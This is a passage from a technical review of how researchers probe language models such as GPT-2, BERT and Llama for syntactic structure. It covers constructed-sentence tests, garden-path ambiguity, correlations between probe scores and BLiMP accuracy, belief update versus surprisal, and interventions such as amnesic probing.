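A recent study of another problem controlled for such a confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help the model when transplanted into a run where it answers directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1, the real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

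The equivalent control for the no-stack probe is to swap hidden states between sentences with the same recent actions. The action history would still be informative, but the hidden states would encode another sentence's words. The resulting increase in perplexity would measure how much the probe relies on GPT-2's hidden states.

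## Tests on constructed sentences

Control experiments estimate how much of a probe's score could come from its own training, but neither they nor an average over a treebank show which sentences the probe gets wrong. Almost half of the links in the Penn Treebank join neighbouring words (the chain baseline scores 48.9%). Suppose that half of all links join neighbours, 40% span a few words and 10% are longer, and that a probe finds 95%, 75% and 40% of them respectively. Its UUAS is 81.5%. If it missed every long link, its score would drop only to 77.5%.

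In ordinary text, a subject is usually close to its verb, is often the nearest noun before it, and agrees with it in number, so a probe that relies on any one of these cues will score well. Researchers can separate the cues by building sentences in which one property varies, or in which two cues favour different words. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, *cat* is closer to *moves*, but the subject is *mouse*.

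### Distance, depth and misleading nouns

Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences of this kind. They trained probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using about 16,600 hand-annotated sentences from the English Web Treebank. The treebank follows Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme shared by treebanks in many languages. They then applied the probes to the constructed sentences without further training and checked whether the spanning tree linked the subject to its verb.

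They used two probes, the distance probe and the polar probe, which most of the same researchers had introduced in 2024. The polar probe also learns a linear map and matches squared distances to the tree, but it recovers the direction and type of each link as well. Write v_e for the mapped vector that runs from the head of link e to its dependent. The training loss is:

```
L       = L_distance + 10 × L_angle
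L_angle = average over pairs of links e, f of ( cos(v_e, v_f) − s(e, f) )²
```

Here s(e, f) is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, so training pushes all subject links toward one direction and all object links toward a perpendicular one. The two parts of the loss can conflict. In *the mouse by the cat beside the fox*, *cat* depends on *mouse* and *fox* depends on *cat* through links of the same type. Two unit steps in the same direction put *mouse* and *fox* at a squared distance of 4, although they are two links apart.

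| Sentence type | Example | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | *The mouse quickly and silently moves* | Subject and verb move apart |
| Prepositional phrases | *The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves* | Subject and verb move apart, with more nouns between them |
| Center embedding | *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves* | Outer subjects move away from their verbs, and the innermost pair gets deeper |
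| Right branching | *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves* | The last clause gets deeper |

Distance alone caused errors. When adverbs, which can't be the subject of a verb, put the subject and verb three words apart, accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the distance probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the extra information in the polar probe's training makes it rely less on surface cues.

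Accuracy also fell with depth. In center-embedded sentences, the innermost subject is always next to its verb, so adding levels makes this pair deeper without moving the words apart. Probe accuracy on the pair still fell. But each level also adds a noun and a verb, so the test does not separate the effect of depth from that of the number of competing words. In right-branching sentences, the probes were more accurate on the first and last clauses than on those in the middle.

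Adding a single prepositional phrase made wrong parses more common than correct ones. In sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*, the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns. The spanning tree then can't include the correct link between *mouse* and *cat*, because the three links would form a loop. Accuracy on the link between subject and verb doesn't reveal this error, because that link counts as found whether or not the verb is also linked to *cat*. Diego-Simón and colleagues detected the error by counting how often the verb was linked to the subject, the other noun, both or neither. BERT-large made it less often than the autoregressive models.

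The polar probe did worse when both nouns were singular, as in the sentence above, than in sentences like *The mouse by the cats moves*, where the verb form rules out *cats*. Next-word prediction shows the opposite effect, because models are more confident of the correct verb form when the second noun has the same number as the subject. The probe also made more errors when the verb was ungrammatical, as in *The mouse by the cat move*. People have similar trouble with misleading nouns and ungrammatical verbs, but they rarely misread a sentence because of a single prepositional phrase. Diego-Simón and colleagues call the resemblance between the probe's errors and people's superficial.

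Word predictability mattered much less. In the treebank, a word's surprisal had almost no effect on accuracy. In the constructed sentences, accuracy rose slightly with the surprisal of the head and fell slightly with that of the dependent. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that the probes should be more accurate on nonsense than on long or deep links. But the probes that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested lost accuracy on invented words. Their result may differ from the surprisal results because even a very unexpected real word has a familiar part of speech.

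Despite these errors, both probes found links far more accurately than the two baselines (raw hidden states and the distance between words in the sentence). However, they had no advantage over the raw hidden states for treebank links at a depth of ten or for the innermost pairs in center-embedded sentences.

### Errors of the probe and errors of the model

Diego-Simón and colleagues give four possible explanations for the errors, and each calls for a different test:

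| Explanation | Source of the error | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Most links in the training trees join neighbours, so the map learns to link neighbours | Probe | Retrain on constructed sentences with long links |
| The model encodes structure in a curved form that a linear map distorts | Probe | Try a nonlinear probe |
| The model does not encode the structure correctly | Model | Check the model's own verb choices in the same sentences |
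| The model receives each sentence without any context | Test conditions | Place each sentence after a suitable prompt |

Retraining the same linear probe would be easier to interpret than trying a nonlinear one, which can learn more on its own.

Results can differ when a probe is trained on constructed sentences, as Lu and colleagues found with sentences they wrote using *told* and *promised*. Qwen3-14B Instruct chose the correct paraphrase in 96% of cases when the nearest noun was the right answer, and far less often when it was the wrong one, but the probe did equally well on both types. The probe's lack of preference for the nearest noun fits the explanation that such a preference comes from short links in the training data, but doesn't prove it. The main verb alone decides which name is correct, so the probe could succeed by recognising verbs that behave like *promise*.

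### Holding the tree distance constant

Constructed sentences can also show whether a probe picks up structure that its training trees leave out. Researchers compare sentences in which two words have the same tree distance. A probe that had learned its task perfectly would return the same distance for each sentence. If a probe's distances differ systematically, something else in the hidden states must be causing the difference, which researchers then have to identify.

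Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, used this method on pairs such as *They seemed to annoy him* and *They wanted to annoy him*. Both sentences have the same dependency tree. Generative syntax, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, gives them different structures. In a common analysis, the clause after *wanted* has an additional outer layer, called CP, which lengthens the path from *they* to every word in the clause. Kennedy trained distance probes on eight models, including two sizes of GPT-2, and applied them to 33,120 sentences with six verbs of each kind. The average distances were:

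| Words | Tree distance | Verbs like *wanted* | Verbs like *seemed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *they* and *annoy* | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| *they* and *him* | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| *they* and *to* | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| *annoy* and *him* (baseline) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The baseline pair lies entirely inside the lower clause, where the extra layer should make no difference, and it made none. The extra layer should also lengthen the distance for *to*, but only two of the eight models individually showed a significant difference. Kennedy suspects that words with little meaning encode structure in an unusual way.

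Meaning may explain the results better. With *wanted*, *they* refers to people who both want something and annoy him, but with *seemed*, it refers only to people who annoy him. Kennedy accepts that this may be the cause, but replies that the models would still be encoding more than a dependency tree. The difference in meaning would explain why *they* is closer to *annoy* with *seemed*, but it gives no reason to expect a difference at *to*.

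### Finite and infinitival clauses

Chen and Chin applied the method to 13 autoregressive models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. They built 1,000 sets of three questions:

- *What did she see him eat?* (bare)
- *What did she expect him to eat?* (infinitival)
- *What did she think he ate?* (finite)

They trained distance probes on the English Web Treebank and measured the distance between the lower subject, *him* or *he*, and the lower verb. By their count, these words are one link apart in all three questions. But compared with the bare question, the probe distance was shorter in the finite question and longer in the infinitival one at most layers of every model. Most differences were between 0.1 and 0.3.

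The number of words in between can't explain both shifts. The word *to* might lengthen the distance in the infinitival question, but the two words being measured are adjacent in both the bare and the finite question. More structure doesn't always mean more distance either, because the finite clause has the most structure and the shortest distance.

Chen and Chin base a prediction on phase theory, which Chomsky developed around 2000. In it, the grammar builds a sentence in chunks called phases. Once a phase is complete, later operations can reach only its edge, so a question word has to leave a lower clause in stages. The two kinds of phase in English are a verb phrase that includes its subject and a CP. *What* crosses one phase boundary on its way to the front in the bare question, two in the infinitival question and three in the finite one. Chen and Chin therefore expected the distance between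 *what* and the lower subject to be greatest in the finite question, and it was in all 13 models.

Explaining the distance between the lower subject and verb requires a further assumption, because phase theory describes grammar, not vectors. Chen and Chin assume that words inside the same completed phase have more similar hidden states. In the infinitival question, a phase boundary separates *him* from *eat*, which should lengthen the distance. The finite question has the same boundary, but it also has a CP that contains both words. The distance gets shorter only if the shared CP has a stronger effect than the boundary. If the distance had been longer, assuming that the boundary has the stronger effect would have explained it equally well.

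### Whether the distance is constant

The argument also depends on the tree distance being constant. Chen and Chin checked this with spaCy, an automatic parser, which gave the lower subject and verb the same distance in all three questions for 98.8% of the items. But the probes learned from Universal Dependencies trees, which treat the lower subject differently. Under the guideline for *xcomp*, the relation for clauses that lack their own subject, *them* in *We expect them to change their minds* is the object of *expect*, two links from *change*. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* includes an example of the same analysis for a bare clause, *let it go*. A finite clause, by contrast, has its own subject, one link from the verb.

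If the English Web Treebank follows these conventions throughout, including for verbs like *see*, the distances are:

| Question | Subject to verb, Chen and Chin | Subject to verb, Universal Dependencies | *What* to subject, Chen and Chin | *What* to subject, Universal Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What did she see him eat?* | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *What did she expect him to eat?* | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
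| *What did she think he ate?* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On these counts, the lower subject and verb are closer in the finite question because the training trees put them closer. The longer distance in the infinitival question could come from *to*, because the distance between words strongly affects these probes. The whole reversal might then have nothing to do with phases. The average probe distances for bare questions, around 2 to 3, also fit the Universal Dependencies counts better than Chen and Chin's. Retraining the probes on trees that attach *him* to *eat* would test this explanation. If the finite distance were still shorter, the annotation could not be the reason.

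The result for *what* and the lower subject is more surprising. The training trees put the two words one link closer in the finite question, yet the probe distance was longer in all 13 models, by a median of 0.10 to 0.50. This may be because an autoregressive model processes words from left to right, so the distance between *what* and *him* can reflect only the words up to *him*. In *What did she see him*, both words may depend on *see*, which puts them two links apart. In *What did she think he*, the word *he* needs a verb that has not yet appeared. If *what* provisionally depends on *think*, then *what* and *he* are three links apart. An unfinished dependency tree could therefore produce the difference without phases.

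This explanation doesn't apply to BERT, whose hidden states take in the whole question. In a preliminary study of BERT that Kennedy describes, the predicted distance between *what* and the lower verb increased with the size of the clause. The two words are one link apart in all three questions, so the target distance is the same, although the main verbs differ.

### Controlling for the main verb

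Chen and Chin repeated the comparison with *expect*, which allows both *What did she expect he ate?* and *What did she expect him to eat?* In all 13 models, the lower subject and verb were further apart in the infinitival question at most layers, with a median difference between 0.19 and 0.39. The main verb's meaning can't explain this ordering, because both questions use the same verb. The Universal Dependencies counts can, since they are 1 for the finite question and 2 for the infinitival one.

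The control does not reproduce the full reversal. *Expect* has no bare version, so Chen and Chin could compare it only with bare questions that use other verbs. In four of the 13 models, the finite distance was longer than that baseline, not shorter. Chen and Chin attribute this to *expect* being a less typical verb for finite clauses, but then the size and even the direction of the finite shift would depend on the verb.

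Chen and Chin's last experiment used activation patching. They ran each model on questions like *What did she expect him to eat?* but replaced the main verb's hidden state in an early layer with that of a verb like *think* from a finite question. The input words did not change, so neither *to* nor the form of the lower verb could cause an effect. They predicted that *what* and *him* would move apart and that *him* and *eat* would move closer together. They predicted the opposite for the reverse swap.

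All four shifts went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. In 3 others, one of the two swaps had the predicted effect on both distances. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between *what* and the lower subject changed in the opposite direction to the prediction in both swaps. Exchanging verbs that take the same kind of clause had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

As Chen and Chin argue, these opposite shifts are evidence against any account in which added structure lengthens every distance. But they don't favour phases over dependencies. If the state of *think* leads the model to predict a finite clause, *him* should move closer to its verb and further from *what*, for the reasons given above. The effects were also strongest when the swap was made in layer 1, where a hidden state contains little information from context, so the swap comes close to replacing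 the verb itself.

The patching experiment shows that the main verb's state affects how the model encodes later words. Chen and Chin leave open whether the model's predictions depend on this effect, and describe phases as one possible account of their results. A stronger test would compare sentences with identical Universal Dependencies trees but different numbers of phases, as in Kennedy's pairs, and use enough verbs to separate the effects of structure from those of meaning.

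### Tests for the incremental probes

The incremental probes cannot use Chen and Chin's finite questions, because the questions' dependency trees are not projective. In *What did she think he ate?*, *what* depends on *ate*, but *think* lies between them on the stack and has to stay there because it is the head of *ate*.

The sentences with adverbs would be a good test of whether the probe is sensitive to distance. In *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, the parser attaches the adverbs to *moves*, leaving *mouse* and *moves* as the top two items on the stack. The correct action is LEFT-ARC, however many adverbs there are. If the probability of LEFT-ARC fell with each added adverb, that would show sensitivity to distance. With context-free vectors, the MLP probe would get the same input every time, so any change in its output when it reads GPT-2's vectors could come only from the way GPT-2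 processes the context.

When a misleading noun comes between the subject and the verb, the parser makes the important decision before it reaches the verb. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, once *by* and *the* are attached to *cat*, the stack is ROOT, *mouse*, *cat*. RIGHT-ARC attaches *cat* to *mouse* and removes *cat* from the stack. GEN leaves *cat* on the stack, and the parser can then link *moves* to both nouns, as the polar probe wrongly does. Because *cat* may still get a modifier, GEN should keep some probability, so the test would have to compare matched sentences. Agreement with the verb cannot affect this decision because GPT-2 has not yet processed the verb. It could matter afterwards, if the beam keeps both parses and the probe gives *moves* a lower probability as the head of *cats* than as the head of *cat*.

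*They seemed to annoy him* and *They wanted to annoy him* require the same actions in the same order, so Kennedy's pairs would keep the training target constant. If the surprisal of those actions differed, part of the difference could come from what the probe itself had learned about the verbs, as with *left* and *performed*. The probe's results on context-free vectors would measure that part.

Eisape and colleagues, and Hanna and Mueller, have already tested incremental probes on another kind of constructed sentence, the beginnings of garden-path sentences. How readily the verb takes an object also affects which continuation the language model gives the higher probability, so the probe's output can be compared directly with the model's predictions.

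## Comparing probe results with model behaviour

The NP/Z ambiguity allows two measurements at nearly the same point in a sentence. After *Even though the band left the party*, GPT-2 assigns a probability to the ending *went on*, and a probe assigns one to the link between *left* and *party*. If both shift toward the same parse when *performed* replaces *left*, the probe may be detecting information that the model's predictions depend on.

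### Verbs that take objects

*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) provides the behavioural half of this comparison. It uses 32 sets of four sentences, such as *When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle*. The sentences in each set differ in the verb (*scratched* can take an object, *struggled* cannot) and in whether a comma follows it. With the comma, *the vet* has to be the subject of *took off*. The garden-path effect is the extra surprisal of *took off* when the comma is missing. If a model is sensitive to which verbs take objects, the effect should be smaller after *struggled*.

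| Model | Training text (tokens) | Garden-path effect | Significantly smaller after *struggled* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, news text | 800 million | yes | yes |
| Recurrent network, Wikipedia | 90 million | yes | yes |
| Recurrent neural network grammar | 1 million | yes | no |
| Recurrent network, same text as the grammar | 1 million | yes, very small | no |

Two networks without a stack showed significant sensitivity to the verb, but the recurrent neural network grammar, which has a stack by design, did not. This sensitivity seems to depend on how much text a model was trained on, so it is not by itself evidence of an explicit parse state.

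Eisape and colleagues extended these sentences by giving each beginning four kinds of ending. One fits only the Z analysis (*went on*), one fits only the NP analysis, one fits both (*that was raging*), and one, a bare period, fits neither. They measured the surprisal of the whole ending, including the final period, because the sentence could still continue in another way until that period. They then compared verbs like *left* with verbs like *performed*.

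In both the smallest GPT-2 and GPT2-XL, the Z ending had a higher surprisal after verbs like *left*. The plot's caption gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake, since the paper's discussion of the plot agrees with the earlier finding. Surprisal hardly changed for the endings that fit both analyses or neither. It did not change for the NP ending either, which was unexpected because a verb that readily takes an object should make that ending more probable.

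Eisape and colleagues measured the MLP probe's surprisal at the first action that separates the two analyses, which is whether to link the verb to the noun. After verbs like *performed*, the probe favoured the Z analysis, in line with GPT-2's predictions for *went on*. They take this as evidence that GPT-2 represents the disambiguation as it happens.

### The unchanged NP ending

A short calculation shows what the unchanged ending could mean. As before, p is the probability that *party* is the object, and m the probability that an object has a modifier still to come. In an ideal model:

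```
S(Z ending)  = −log2(1 − p) − log2 P(ending | Z)
S(NP ending) = −log2 p      − log2 P(ending | NP)
S(RIGHT-ARC) = −log2 p      − log2(1 − m)
```

If the last term in each line is the same for both verbs, only the first term affects the difference between the verbs. Suppose p is 0.95 after *left* and 0.8 after *performed*. Then the surprisal of the Z ending is 2 bits higher after *left*, but the surprisal of the NP ending is only 0.25 bits lower. So the result for the NP ending may just mean that GPT-2 strongly favours the object analysis after both verbs. This is plausible, because these beginnings have no comma and a noun phrase right after a verb is usually its object. Alternatively, the words of the NP ending may fit the two verbs differently in meaning, which could hide a change in p.

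If the first explanation is right, the surprisal of RIGHT-ARC should also differ by only 0.25 bits between the verbs, because it contains the same term, −log2 p, as the surprisal of the NP ending. If it differs by much more, the probe and GPT-2 imply different probabilities for the object analysis, even though both show an effect in the same direction on *went on*. Eisape and colleagues plot the effects but do not compare their sizes in this way.

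The agreement for *went on* could also come from the probe's own training on the treebank. A stricter test would use the same pair of verbs, vary the rest of the sentence, and check whether larger differences in the probe's output still go with larger differences in GPT-2's surprisal.

### Parses with matching and mismatching endings

In a second test, Eisape and colleagues calculated the likelihood of each parse twice, once with an ending that fits it and once with the ending for the other parse. All three incremental probes gave the parses a lower likelihood with the mismatched ending, and the MLP probe showed the largest difference.

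GPT-2's hidden states for the beginning are the same whichever ending follows, so the difference must come from the actions after *party*. With the wrong ending, some of these actions may pair words very oddly, for example by making an adverb the head of *party*. A probe could reject such a pair from the parts of speech alone.

The test also compares each parse with itself, whereas resolving an ambiguity means choosing between two parses of the same sentence. Some invented likelihoods show the difference:

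| Parse | With the NP ending | With *went on* |
|---|---|---|
| NP | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Each parse does better with its own ending than with the other, as in the reported results, but the NP parse does better than its rival with both endings. The result therefore shows that the probes respond to the endings, but it doesn't show that they arrive at the right analysis. The test also doesn't use GPT-2's next-word probabilities, so it adds nothing to the comparison with behaviour.

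### Probe scores and grammatical choices in 32 models

Both tests concern a single ambiguity in two sizes of one model. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether models with better probe scores also make better grammatical choices. They tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 were autoregressive, 7 were bidirectional, and 4 combined a bidirectional encoder with an autoregressive decoder.

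Agarwal and colleagues tested grammatical choices with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs each, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. One pair is *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina* and the same sentence with *aggravates*. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For the bidirectional models, they masked each word in turn and added up the log probabilities for the masked words.

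They trained three syntactic probes on Penn Treebank sentences with automatically produced trees:

- The distance probe of Hewitt and Manning, limited to 256 dimensions.
- An orthogonal version of it, which rotates the hidden states and then stretches or shrinks each axis separately.
- A head-word probe, which picks the head of each word from the other words and ROOT.

A model with better hidden states overall might do well on both probing and BLiMP for reasons unrelated to trees. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe. It takes two words with the same part of speech from the same sentence and predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors, which are fixed vectors computed from how often words occur together. To check that this probe discards context, they applied it to 500 words, each in ten different sentences. A word's hidden states varied from sentence to sentence,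 but after the probe's linear map they were almost identical.

They then fitted a line to predict BLiMP accuracy from the probe score on BLiMP's grammatical sentences, with each model as one data point:

| Probe | Slope | p | Adjusted R² | p with the control probe added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.214 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.266 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | 0.700 |

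A slope of 0.133 means that ten more points of UUAS go with 1.3 more points of BLiMP accuracy. Adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation between models the line explains, and here it is at most 5%. None of the slopes differs significantly from zero.

Of the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement, where a reflexive pronoun has to match its noun (as in *the girls saw themselves*), gave a significant result after correction for multiple tests. The slope was 0.165 for the distance probe (p = 0.019) and 0.173 for the orthogonal probe (p = 0.002). The distance probe's slope was slightly negative for subject-verb agreement, where one would expect the tree to matter most.

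Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the anaphor result is spurious, because the control probe produced a similar one. The control probe predicted accuracy on irregular forms, such as *the forgotten book* as opposed to *the forgot book*, with a slope of 0.287 (p = 0.009). Their caution is reasonable, but the anaphor result remained significant when they added the control probe to the regression, so whatever the control probe measures does not explain it. A better reason for doubt is that the head-word probe did not reproduce the anaphor result. The two probes that found it gave the models almost the same scores, so the second finding adds little evidence to the first.

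### Individual links and sentences

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probe's results with the model's sentence by sentence, using four difficult BLiMP sets. Two test agreement across a misleading noun, and two test whether a question word such as *what* has a gap to fill later in the sentence. For each set, they chose a critical link, such as the one between *prints* and *aggravate*, and checked whether the distance probe found it in the sentences where the model chose correctly. In three of the four sets, the probe and model outcomes matched in only 40 to 60% of pairs for most models.

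The rate at which probe and model outcomes match depends heavily on how often each is right, so a rate near chance doesn't show that they are unrelated. Suppose the probe finds the link in 50% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 90%. If the outcomes are unrelated, they match in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of cases. If they are as closely related as possible, so that the model is right every time the probe finds the link, they match in only 60%. A correlation that takes the two accuracies into account would be easier to interpret.

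A last test compared the UUAS of sentences from pairs that a model judged correctly with that of sentences from pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets showed a significantly higher score for the correct pairs in at least five models. Because this comparison is made within each model, it bears more directly on mechanism than the regressions do. But UUAS counts every link in the sentence, and most links are irrelevant to the grammatical contrast. If a probe finds the link between *prints* and *aggravate* but misses the one between *every* and *vase*, its score drops even though the choice of verb doesn't depend on the missed link. And when a model makes few mistakes, there are too few wrong pairs to detect a difference.

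### What a correlation across models can show

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that how well linear probes recover syntax "does not at all" predict performance on targeted tests. Their results give strong reason not to rank models' grammar by UUAS, but "not at all" goes too far as a statistical claim. The regression for the distance probe corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. If the 32 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.57, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the models belong to the same families.

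The narrow spread of scores makes a relationship harder to find. If all the models' UUAS scores lie within ten points of each other, the fitted line predicts a difference of at most 1.3 points in BLiMP accuracy between the best and the worst, which other differences between the models can easily hide. Agarwal and colleagues mention the small variation in BLiMP accuracy when they discuss the head-word probe.

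Even a precise estimate of the correlation would reveal little about the mechanism inside any one model. If all 32 models chose verb forms using equally good internal parses, some might still do better on BLiMP because they had learned more rare words. The correlation would then be zero even though every model used its parse. Conversely, more training could improve both the probe score and the grammatical choices, producing a correlation even if neither depended on the other. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, finds that models rank in a similar order on all of BLiMP's phenomena. A correlation across models therefore mainly tests whether the probe score rises with general ability.

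Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models. They write that, without a correlation, there was no causal question to pursue. But the example of the equally good parses shows that a cause present in every model can produce no correlation across models. Editing hidden states could reveal such a cause.

The probes and the model's predictions also differ in timing, because the probes recover a tree from the hidden states of the whole sentence. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, the link between subject and verb depends on the hidden state of *aggravate*, which an autoregressive model computes only after it has assigned that word a probability. A probe meant to explain that prediction should test whether, at *vase*, the model still has *prints* available as the subject of the coming verb. Incremental probes test this more directly, but Agarwal and colleagues did not include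 any.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, probed for grammaticality itself. Using examples from the linguistics literature, they took the direction from the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences to that of grammatical ones, and tested it on BLiMP in 25 models. It succeeded on 13.4% of the sets of sentence pairs in the smallest model and 94.0% in the best. They also used the probe to choose the grammatical sentence in each pair. It did between 13.4 points worse and 6.9 points better than the models' own probabilities, and relatively better in larger models. The probe did better on some sets in nearly every model, while the probabilities did better on others.

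Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a similar probe on ordinary sentences and scrambled copies of them. On BLiMP, its scores correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with the sentences' length-adjusted log probabilities. The probe was better than probability at detecting grammatical errors and worse at detecting implausible meanings. So the probability of a sentence depends on more than the model's grammar. BLiMP reduces this problem by comparing sentences that differ in only a word or two. But if even a probe for grammaticality diverges this much from the model's output, we should not expect a probe for trees to match it closely.

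### Parse beliefs and word surprisal

Part of this divergence would exist even in an ideal reader, one who knows the exact probability of every analysis and every word. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, use a formula that splits surprisal into two parts. Let Y be the syntactic analysis, P(Y) its probability before the word w, and P(Y | w) its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule gives, for any analysis that remains possible:

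```
log 1/P(w)  =  log P(Y | w)/P(Y)  +  log 1/P(w | Y)
```

The left side does not depend on Y, so averaging the right side over the updated probabilities P(Y | w) leaves the total unchanged. The average of the first term is the belief update, which measures how far the word shifts the probabilities of the analyses (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). The average of the second term is how surprising the word remains given an analysis chosen according to the updated probabilities. Neither average can be negative, so the belief update is never larger than the surprisal.

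Suppose that, after *Even though the band left the party*, the NP analysis has a probability of 0.7 and the Z analysis 0.3. Here are four possible next words with invented probabilities:

| Next word | P(word given NP) | P(word given Z) | Surprisal (bits) | Belief update | Remaining word uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *went* | 0 | 0.1 | 5.06 | 1.74 | 3.32 |
| *collapsed* | 0 | 0.005 | 9.38 | 1.74 | 7.64 |
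| *early* | 0.03 | 0 | 5.57 | 0.51 | 5.06 |
| *that* | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5.64 | 0 | 5.64 |

*Collapsed* is far more surprising than *went*, but both rule out the NP analysis and cause the same update. *That* is also more surprising than *went*, but it doesn't change the reader's beliefs about these two analyses.

A model could parse a sentence perfectly and still fail on BLiMP, which pairs *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina* with the same sentence using *aggravates*. The two sentences are identical before the verb, so the model's representation of their structure is the same up to that point. The choice then depends on how probable each verb form is given that structure, and a model may have identified the right subject but learned the wrong verb form for it. A tree probe measures only the structure, not the verb probabilities.

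In the sentences of Futrell and colleagues, the comma makes the Z analysis practically certain before *took off* appears. According to the formula, *took off* then causes no update, and its surprisal consists of the remaining word uncertainty. Subtracting this from the surprisal without the comma leaves the belief update, provided that the comma doesn't otherwise change how likely *took off* is. Eisape and colleagues compared verbs without such a subtraction, so part of their effect may reflect how well *went on* fits with *left* or *performed* in meaning.

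### Human readers

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know which of the two quantities better predicts how long people take to read garden-path sentences. To get probabilities for whole trees, they built a parser from RoBERTa-large and trained it on sentences with the later words masked. This training changed RoBERTa's weights, so the parser is a fine-tuned model rather than a probe, and its success is not evidence of what an unmodified language model encodes.

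Zhou and colleagues used reading times from 2,000 people for three types of garden-path sentence. People slow down least in sentences like *The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm*, more in NP/Z sentences, and most in sentences like *The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm*, where *fed* means "who was fed". Belief update was the only measure that reproduced this order. Word surprisal predicted about the same slowdown for the hardest type as for the easiest. The fit improved when Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to the most probable parses when calculating the update.

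Belief update still underestimated the slowdowns, and within a type of ambiguity it was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences were harder. The choice of annotation also mattered, since standard Universal Dependencies trees often failed to produce the human pattern in preliminary tests. The results thus support belief update more as an explanation of differences between types of ambiguity than of reading difficulty in general.

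There is independent evidence that surprisal and the size of the update differ in people. Vigly, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process*, measured reading times for misspelled words. A misspelling is very improbable as a string of letters but often leaves little doubt about the intended word, so it has a high surprisal and causes a small update. Reading times followed the size of the update. The usual argument for surprisal treats the two quantities as equal, but *Comprehension effort as the cost of inference* explains that this argument assumes a deterministic relationship between the interpretation and the input.

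One could calculate a belief update from an incremental probe by comparing the probabilities of the parses in its beam before and after each word. The MLP probe would be a poor choice for this, because in the earlier example *went* hardly changed the relative probabilities of the NP and Z parses, even though people slow down at that word.

The gap between models and people may also arise because people keep fewer analyses in mind. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with recurrent neural network grammars that kept between 1 and 1,000 parses. Keeping fewer parses generally made the garden-path effects larger, but keeping only one gave the smallest effects because that parse was usually bad even in the unambiguous sentences. The predicted slowdowns stayed far below the human ones, even when the researchers removed every correct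 parse and left only the misleading analysis. The models still gave the disambiguating word too high a probability under an analysis that makes it ungrammatical. Timkey and colleagues infer that people do extra work to revise a parse, which surprisal does not capture. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) complicates this conclusion by showing that, after fine-tuning on garden-path sentences, a language model's surprisal could account for both garden-path effects and reading times in ordinary text.

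## Interventions guided by probes

A probe's output and a model's predictions may shift together because both depend on the same words. To test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes, researchers change the hidden states while keeping the words fixed. If it does, its predictions should shift in the direction the probe implies.

Such experiments are necessary because networks can encode things they had no reason to learn. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from the networks' sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% for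 guessing. Its accuracy was at most two points higher for networks trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 61–63%, still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which only the first letter of each string mattered, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect this noise well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

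The result only partly applies to GPT-2. Syntax helps with predicting the next word, so GPT-2 probably uses at least some of its syntactic information. But the states that a probe reads may still have no effect on the prediction at a given word.

### Removing a property

One way to test for use is to delete the information and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed from every hidden state the directions that the probe read. For a single direction w of length 1, the step is:

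```
h' = h − (w · h) w
```

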